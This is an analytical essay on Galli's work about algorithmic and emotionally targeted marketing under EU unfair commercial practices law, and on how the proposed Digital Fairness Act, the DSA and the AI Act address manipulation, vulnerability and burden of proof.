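Nobody programmed the software to identify drunk customers, and its data contain no entry for intoxication. Employees who examined the correlation might not realise that it reflects intoxication. Similarly, if sales rise when important costs appear further down the page, the software will put them there without anyone deciding to hide them. Galli calls such systems amoral rather than immoral, because they optimise for a target without a concept of unfair distortion.

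The trader cannot use lack of intent as a defence. In *UPC*, a cable company had given a customer wrong information by mistake, and the Court held that it made no difference whether the company had acted deliberately. An authority can therefore act against the trader for what the checkout software does, without attributing a state of mind to the software or finding a guilty employee.

This solves most of the legal problem, but the authority still has to discover the moving button and show its likely effect, and there may be no internal memo describing a plan. The trader's knowledge also matters under Article 9(c), on aggressive practices, which refers to exploiting a misfortune or circumstance "of which the trader is aware". A company whose software found the drunk customers by itself could say it was unaware of their condition. Professional diligence may offer a better basis, since consumers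 can reasonably expect a firm to check what its optimising software has learned about them.

### Deception

The directive applies to a false statement about a product whether a person or a program composes it. The harder cases concern what traders say, or fail to say, about data. In a case German consumer organisations brought against Facebook, a Berlin court accepted that agreeing to data processing to use a service can be a transactional decision. The directive's blacklist forbids traders to call a product free if the consumer has to pay anything beyond unavoidable costs such as delivery. Galli notes that this entry does not mention money, so payment in data could count.

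The Italian competition authority applied similar reasoning in November 2018, when it fined Facebook 10 million euros, partly for emphasising to new users that the service was free without adequately telling them that the company collected their data for commercial purposes. Galli welcomes this use of the directive because collecting data and marketing to people are becoming hard to separate. An A/B test, for instance, delivers an advertisement and gathers information about the recipient at the same time.

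But an authority that relies on the rules against deception can only examine how a company describes its use of data. Privacy policies often give purposes as vague as "marketing", and Galli thinks authorities could demand more detail. Yet if a company clearly explained that it profiles customers to find out when they are most likely to give in, these rules would not require it to change anything, because it would not have deceived anyone.

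Personalisation itself raises a similar problem. Article 6 covers the overall presentation, so even the layout of a page can be misleading. But selecting products for one customer need not create a false impression of those products, though the customer may not know about the selection. In a behavioural study for the Commission, fewer than half of the participants correctly identified targeted advertisements and personalised rankings.

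The 2019 amending directive added disclosure requirements. Traders must tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, and those who let people search the offers of different sellers must explain the main parameters behind the ranking. Failing to disclose clearly that a seller paid for a higher place is now on the blacklist. But traders can explain a ranking in general terms, and they do not have to reveal their algorithms or account for an individual customer's results. Galli expects consumer groups, researchers and competitors to make better use of this information than shoppers will. He does not think any amount of it can correct the imbalance created by the trader's control of the interface.

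A disclosure duty may achieve little with voice assistants. Galli found that Amazon's and Google's sales pages described the devices' household uses without clearly stating their commercial role. Someone who asks a speaker for the best pizzeria may believe the answer is objective when the restaurant has paid to be recommended. A spoken answer can't carry a visual label like the one a website can put next to a paid result, and Galli leaves open how a trader should disclose the payment.

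### Aggression

The rules on aggressive practices protect freedom of choice even when the consumer has all the facts. Of these practices, undue influence looks like the best fit for algorithmic marketing. In the 2020 article, Galli reasoned that a firm with detailed data and control over the interface holds a position of power over the consumer, as the definition requires. He is more doubtful in the thesis, because the definition also requires pressure.

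The Court of Justice has said little about what counts as pressure. In *Orange Polska*, a courier brought customers a telecoms contract and waited while they decided whether to sign. The Court held that the courier's presence was not aggressive in itself. The practice would be aggressive only if the courier also did something, such as hurrying customers, that would make them uncomfortable and confuse their thinking. In *Wind Tre*, companies had sold SIM cards with paid services already switched on, without properly informing buyers. The Court decided the case under the blacklist and so avoided defining undue influence.

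The legal scholars Eliza Mik and Anne-Lise Sibony doubt that undue influence covers software that steers people gently. Galli replies that the directive does not define pressure and that a dictionary definition of the word includes strong persuasion. This is weak support, because the directive requires pressure that significantly limits the ability to make an informed decision. His better argument is that a formal option to opt out does not make people free if they lack the practical means to use it. He also cites *Purely Creative* (C-428/11), in which the Court recognised that false prize notices exploit the psychological effect of apparently having won. However, the traders in that case had lied about the prize, and their practice was already on the blacklist.

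Galli's closest example of soft influence is the other half of the Italian case against Facebook. The company had preselected the broadest consent to sharing data with other sites and apps, and warned users that changing the setting would limit what they could do. The authority found this to be undue influence. In January 2020, the regional administrative court in Rome annulled that finding, though it upheld the one on deception. The case shows that an authority was willing to treat a default setting as pressure, but it is weak evidence that courts will agree.

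Article 9(c) might cover some kinds of targeting even without a broader concept of pressure. Lawyers usually understand the misfortunes it mentions as bereavement, illness or accidents. Galli asks whether it could cover advertisements aimed at Facebook users listed as divorced or widowed. It may well do so for a recent widow. But the circumstance must be grave enough to impair judgement, so it is difficult to extend the provision to everyone whose tiredness or boredom software can detect.

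Scholars have not settled these questions since. In *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, Jakubek (2026) finds diverging interpretations of both undue influence and professional diligence. The European Law Institute warns in its *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness* that uncertainty about which manipulative designs the directive covers deters people from suing to enforce it, because they may have to pay the other side's costs.

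Harassment is easier to adapt to digital marketing because it concerns intrusion. The blacklist prohibits sellers from refusing to leave a consumer's home and from making persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media. When Galli wrote the thesis, the Court was considering *StWL* (C-102/20), a case about advertisements that appeared among the messages in a free email inbox. In November 2021 it held that these can be persistent and unwanted solicitations if they appear often and regularly enough and the user has not consented. Harassment is harder to establish when the advertising comes from a smart speaker. Galli argues that the law has traditionally kept the home free of advertising, but the owner bought the device and asked it a question, and a single suggestion in reply is not persistent.

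### Emotional targeting

Advertisers have always used humour, music and desire, and EU law allows this as long as the commercial information remains recognisable. The average consumer is expected to consider the product and its price despite the mood an advert creates. These rules concern the content of a message, whereas emotional targeting depends mainly on who receives the message and when.

Galli illustrates the difference with an 18-year-old who has spent the week reading about diets and about depression linked to being overweight. Friends invite her out on Saturday night, and she comes home worrying about what to wear. On Facebook, she sees an advertisement for a black leather jacket at 30% off with instant shipping, and she spends her week's pocket money on it. The advertisement makes no emotional claim and may be entirely accurate, but the concern is that a system may have predicted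 how she would feel at that moment. This sort of timing is already possible. *Timed influence* reports that some gambling apps can target users who seem to be at a sports event.

Cartwright and Hyde (2023), in *Emotion Targeting and UCPs*, consider treating such conduct under the directive as either an aggressive practice or a breach of professional diligence. Galli finds the diligence route more promising. Drawing on the Danish marketing-law scholar Jan Trzaskowski, he suggests that traders breach this standard if they use emotional information when they should know that doing so is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour. Industry codes do little to define the standard. A 2012 neuromarketing code, for example, protects volunteers in brain-scanning studies but does not address software that reads people's emotions remotely, and compliance is voluntary.

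Public expectations may be more useful, because the directive defines diligence by what traders may reasonably be expected to do. Galli cites a British survey by Andrew McStay in which half of the respondents rejected emotion-detecting technologies in any form, and about a third accepted them only if they did not identify individuals. These results support a stricter standard of care. But the general clause also requires a material distortion, so, as with Jane, an authority would face the difficulty of proving that the jacket advertisement impaired the young woman's decision.

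A rule aimed at exploitation could make the use of her mood central to the case, without requiring anyone to work out what she would have bought in a better mood. Brenncke's *Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* discusses regulation of this kind, which expressly recognises how a practice affects people's cognitive and emotional biases and tries to counteract that effect.

### Hacker's account and the case for relevant offers

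Hacker (2023), in *Manipulation by algorithms*, similarly finds existing law ill-equipped to deal with machine learning that targets cognitive or emotional weaknesses. He distinguishes two dimensions of manipulation. People may be unaware that someone is influencing them, or they may be unable to choose rationally. Galli's cases often involve only the first. Jane does not know why she sees the cosmetic, but she can still think about whether to buy it, whereas the drunk customer may be unable to think clearly about the credit.

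Hacker also points out that a trader can exploit consumers' weaknesses without targeting anybody. If a lender offers everyone a contract with a low introductory rate followed by a steep increase, the people who accept it will mostly be short-sighted, so the lender doesn't need to profile them. This counts against treating personalisation as the source of the problem, because a ban on using personal data to find consumers' weak moments would still allow such contracts.

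Hacker argues that unfair-practices, data protection and privacy law have to work together on targeted offers, his main subject. This has an advantage over relying on the directive alone, because a trader who targets a weakness must first learn or infer who has it. Data protection law can restrict the trader at that stage, before anyone has to prove how an advertisement affected a buyer's decision. Galli also wants authorities to take data protection breaches into account, but most of his chapter is about reinterpreting the directive's own concepts.

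Hacker accepts that machine learning may also match products to consumers' preferences better. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde list relevance, informativeness and credibility among the benefits of personalised marketing, but warn that it makes people more susceptible to persuasion. Defenders of personalisation add that competition should correct the remaining problems, because customers leave sellers who disappoint them.

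Galli replies that this assumes sellers know what people really want and always benefit from providing it. He cites the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who argue in *Phishing for Phools* that free markets reward firms for exploiting ignorance and bias, because firms that hold back lose business to those that don't. Galli thinks algorithmic marketing strengthens their argument. Unlike a poster or a list price, an offer that appears only on one customer's phone is hidden from competitors, so they cannot easily expose it or respond with a fairer one.

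This is a good answer to the claim that markets will correct manipulation. It does not show that tailored offers usually harm the people who receive them, and the same profit motive leads firms to make offers that customers welcome. Competition also works better for some products than others. If Jane dislikes the cosmetic, she will know within days and can buy another brand, but a borrower may not discover the true cost of a loan for years. Galli's argument is therefore strongest for credit, long subscriptions and other purchases where buyers learn of a mistake late or not at all.

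## The reform proposals, their reception and the law since 2022

Galli suggests four changes to the directive in the conclusion of his thesis. Undue influence should cover algorithmic practices that steer people without openly pressuring them. Legislators should work with the industry to add new algorithmic practices to the blacklist. Traders should have to prove that their algorithmic environments are fair. Professional diligence should also require them to look for risks of manipulation in advance, much as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires firms to assess risks to personal data. Galli covers all four ideas in less than two pages and leaves the details for further study. He returned to reform in 2022 in the book's new final chapter, and in the abstract he lists the AI Act among the policies the book covers.

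No journal appears to have reviewed the book. The policy texts closest to it make similar arguments but do not cite it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, a brief published six months before the Commission's proposal of that name, recommend several of the same reforms but build on the BEUC reports that Helberger and Micklitz co-wrote. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, credits academics with showing that the line between average and vulnerable consumers is hard to maintain, and links to the 2021 BEUC report. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) presents the proposal as a response to the Commission's own review of consumer law, a mandate from its president and resolutions of the European Parliament. Similarities between the new laws and Galli's proposals are therefore not evidence that the book influenced them.

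### The laws that followed

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates online intermediaries. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. A design can breach the article without putting pressure on users, so the wording comes close to Galli's first proposal. But the article excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. Since the directive covers almost everything a trader does to sell to consumers, this exclusion removes most algorithmic marketing from Article 25, and authorities must still rely on the directive there, despite its gaps.

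The AI Act's bans on manipulation have applied since February 2025. They cover AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In both cases, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, a test that legislators took almost word for word from the directive. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Jane's 20-euro cosmetic is far below that threshold, but software that repeatedly pushed people in financial trouble into expensive credit might reach it.

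In October 2024 the Commission published its Fitness Check, a review of how the directive and two other consumer laws had worked between 2017 and 2023. It concluded that their general principles were still sound but that there were gaps and legal uncertainties. According to Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems*, the review found that the laws had only partly achieved a high level of consumer protection, and pointed to imbalances of power and information. This is close to Galli's diagnosis. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* records that the Commission also blamed diverging national rules and weak enforcement, and new definitions would do little to improve enforcement.

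The Commission responded with the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which it proposed on 11 November 2026. The Act would repeal the directive and move its general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its blacklist into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also add a chapter on digital fairness with nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text.

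### Influence without pressure

If undue influence no longer required pressure, an authority could act against a trader who used data and control of the interface to limit a consumer's choice, however gently. But the law would be less certain, because pressure is one of the things that currently separates undue influence from ordinary persuasion. Without it, every effective advertisement by a firm with a lot of data might qualify as undue influence. The thesis does not propose a replacement for the pressure requirement.

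The Commission says it is carrying over the substance of the rules on aggressive practices. A new Article 10 would address gentler influence by forbidding traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface and has no exclusion for practices covered by consumer law. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of the digital fairness chapter is unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to show a lack of professional diligence.

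The checkout software that learns to get a button past drunk customers unnoticed would probably breach Article 10, because the button is part of an interface. Galli's other cases fit less well. The leather jacket advertisement was ordinary, and the objection is to who saw it and when. The word "otherwise" may also cause trouble, because it suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves kinds of material distortion. If courts read it that way, they will again have to decide whether the practice impaired anyone's ability to choose.

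The proposal would settle Galli's doubt about pages that keep people browsing without selling them anything in particular. Article 3(3) would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision, as the 2021 guidance already suggested. Article 17 would mostly require traders to let users switch off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for using an app every day.

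Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), thinks this leaves too much to users and expects a repeat of cookie banners. The Commission considered making traders switch the features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. These people chose to respond and already supported new rules, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants. A better reason for concern is that the company that profits from the scrolling also designs the switch. Article 29 partly deals with this by banning interface design that undermines compliance with the chapter.

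### A longer blacklist

Galli wants the blacklist to include conduct that conflicts with consumers' expectations of freedom and autonomy, even when no information is false or missing. Authorities could then prohibit it without arguing over its effect. Involving the industry would help because marketers know what their systems do, but they also have an interest in narrow entries. A list of techniques also quickly becomes outdated when software can try thousands of variants and may end up using one that falls just outside the wording.

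The DFA would add ten deceptive designs to the blacklist, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Domínguez de Olazábal observes that existing law often prohibits these designs already, but that requiring regulators to argue each case has not stopped the designs from spreading. This is a good argument for a list, but it applies less to personalised marketing, because these three designs would be objectionable even if every visitor saw the same screen.

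Article 10(3) would let the Commission keep the blacklist current by adding or changing entries on deceptive design through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. Until now only the legislature could amend the blacklist. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, since traders also invent unfair practices offline. The constitutional difficulty is that the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and an outright ban on a commercial practice could well be one.

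Broad blacklist entries can also prohibit useful practices. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), a press release from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, its head of policy, Alexandre Roure, warns that the ban on repeated prompting could catch reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication or review privacy settings. Legislators can make an exception for such reminders, but the example shows why the directive limited its blacklist to practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Few algorithmic practices meet that standard. For example, showing an advertisement when a person is most likely to respond is objectionable if it offers a loan to someone desperate, but harmless if it offers an umbrella to someone caught in the rain.

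### Who has to prove fairness

Article 12 of the directive already allows a court or authority to require a trader to substantiate factual claims, such as a claim that a cream removes wrinkles. Galli's proposal would also allow them to require the trader to show that a whole algorithmic environment is fair. In Jane's case, the seller would have to explain what its system was set to maximise, which data it used and what its tests had shown. The best reason for the change is that only the seller has this information.

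A general reversal would burden traders heavily, though. Proving that a system does not manipulate anyone is much harder than proving that a cream works, especially when experts disagree about what manipulation is. A small shop that rents its advertising tools from a platform may not know how the tools choose an audience. It could be held liable because its supplier will not explain the software.

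Most later proposals would place the burden on traders only when something triggers it. Albert and colleagues quote a 2024 report by Micklitz and others that would require a trader to explain itself and disclose evidence once there is an indication of an unfair practice, although Albert and colleagues' own list of demands states the duty more broadly. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would require traders to prove compliance if consumers signal possible misconduct. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* asks for a list of borderline tactics that the law would presume unfair unless the trader proves otherwise. A trigger is better than Galli's general rule because it forces firms to open their records in suspicious cases without making every online shop prepare a defence.

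According to *Digital Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission consulted on reversing the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty obtaining the information they need. The outline at the start of the DFA proposal lists new rules on dark patterns, influencers, personalisation, addictive design, prices and contracts, along with unspecified "horizontal measures", but does not name a reversed burden of proof. The longer blacklist and Article 5(4)(c) reduce what an authority has to prove, but they do not give it access to the trader's data.

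### Diligence as risk management

Galli's last proposal would add some substance to the requirement of professional diligence, which he finds nearly empty. Under the GDPR, a firm planning a high-risk use of personal data must first describe it, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out its safeguards. Galli would require marketers to take similar technical and organisational precautions against manipulation. The seller with the moving button, for example, would have to check what its software had learned before relying on it.

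Consumer and digital rights groups have asked for much the same. BEUC wants businesses' diligence to include fairness by design and by default. EDRi (2026) calls for services to keep design logs, run fairness tests and complete impact assessments for systems that influence decisions. Albert and colleagues go further, proposing a standard of "digital professional diligence" that a trader would breach by exploiting digital vulnerability, even if it had met EDRi's documentation duties.

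Experience with the DSA suggests why that difference matters. The act already requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the design of their services. Albert and colleagues find that, after three rounds of assessments, platforms have largely avoided examining their recommendation systems and interfaces, and have concentrated on "bad actors" who post illegal or harmful content. Firms have little reason to identify their most profitable features as dangerous. The GDPR is also an awkward model for Galli, because he argues in the thesis that it has liberalised algorithmic marketing. Risk assessments would still leave records that an authority could demand, but they need to be backed by a substantive rule.

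The DFA sets out its new duties in specific articles and, according to the Commission, keeps the substance of the general clause. Specific duties are easier to comply with and enforce. However, Albert and colleagues had warned that the underlying problem is the conflict between the provider's interests and the user's, which rules about isolated decisions cannot address. They wanted to ban "hostile and unfair design" as such. That ban would cover more than Galli's proposals do, but few firms could tell in advance whether they were breaking it, because every shop's interests differ from its customers' to some extent.

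### Vulnerability and personalised offers

Article 5(3) of the DFA would amend the directive's list of what makes consumers vulnerable, replacing infirmity with disability and adding misfortunes or other circumstances grave enough to impair a person's judgement. The addition comes from the rules on aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not only from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal complains that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough", and stresses that money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to a seller.

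Both have a point, because the new wording admits more causes of vulnerability but sets a high threshold for the added ones. A recent widow or a drunk customer could meet it. Clara, who sees a beauty subscription on Monday morning after sleeping badly, almost certainly could not, because a short night is unlikely to count as a grave circumstance. The proposal therefore moves towards Galli's view that vulnerability depends on the situation, but rejects the view that every online consumer is vulnerable.

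Industry, by contrast, objects to the definition's breadth. In the CCIA press release, Peters complains that it now includes conditions such as addiction and financial distress, which platforms would have to foresee. This could push firms to monitor users more closely and process sensitive data, against the GDPR's principle of collecting as little as possible. The objection has some force if courts expect every trader to know its customers' troubles, but much less for a firm that already predicts those troubles to sell things, since it can foresee them without collecting new data.

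Articles 12 and 13 of the DFA deal with personalisation directly. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health or religion. The DSA has similar rules for online platforms, and the DFA would extend them to other traders. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article obliges traders to process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer belongs to these groups. This addresses the industry's privacy objection to these two bans, but it makes them easier to avoid, because a trader who doesn't check rarely has reasonable certainty.

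Article 12 might help Clara if an authority treated the app's estimate of her sleep as health data, but it would not help Jane, because her interest in gardening is not sensitive. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Galli thinks the law should focus on when a trader uses technology to exploit a weakness, and that ban would have come closest to doing so. Without it, an authority that wants to challenge the timing of an offer to an adult must still rely mainly on the general rules from 2005 if the timing was based on data that are not sensitive.

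### Enforcement and the industry's case

Retailers doubt that the law needs such a large revision. In a joint statement included in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three associations cite their own 2024 study, which found existing rules largely adequate against dark patterns and recommended stronger enforcement with targeted adjustments. They say the proposal would burden retailers that already comply while sellers outside the EU ignore the rules. CCIA Europe adds that different authorities would supervise similar practices under the DSA, the GDPR and the DFA. The associations have an interest in lighter rules, but the Commission also identifies insufficient enforcement as a problem, and new rules may not change the behaviour of traders who already ignore the law.

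The change from a directive to a regulation is partly meant to deal with this. The Commission wants to investigate and punish some infringements itself, and it can only enforce provisions that apply directly. Under the proposal, it could act against widespread infringements with an EU dimension and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The retail associations accept that a stronger role for the Commission could help, provided its powers are clear and proportionate. The thesis's four proposals include nothing comparable, although central enforcement might do more to make a large platform change its interface than a better definition of undue influence would.

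The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. BEUC supports the proposal. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give the first reactions of German researchers. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück, calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in twenty years. He thinks it fits well with the DSA and the AI Act because it covers matters they leave out, such as AI agents that shop for people.

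Busch especially likes the rule on free trials. Traders would have to remind consumers when a trial ends, and a paid contract would begin only if the consumer expressly confirmed it. Nobody would need to show that the original offer was manipulative or that the consumer was vulnerable when accepting it, because the consumer would decide again later, perhaps in a different mood. But the rule covers only free trials, and Busch points out that a trader could avoid it by charging one euro.
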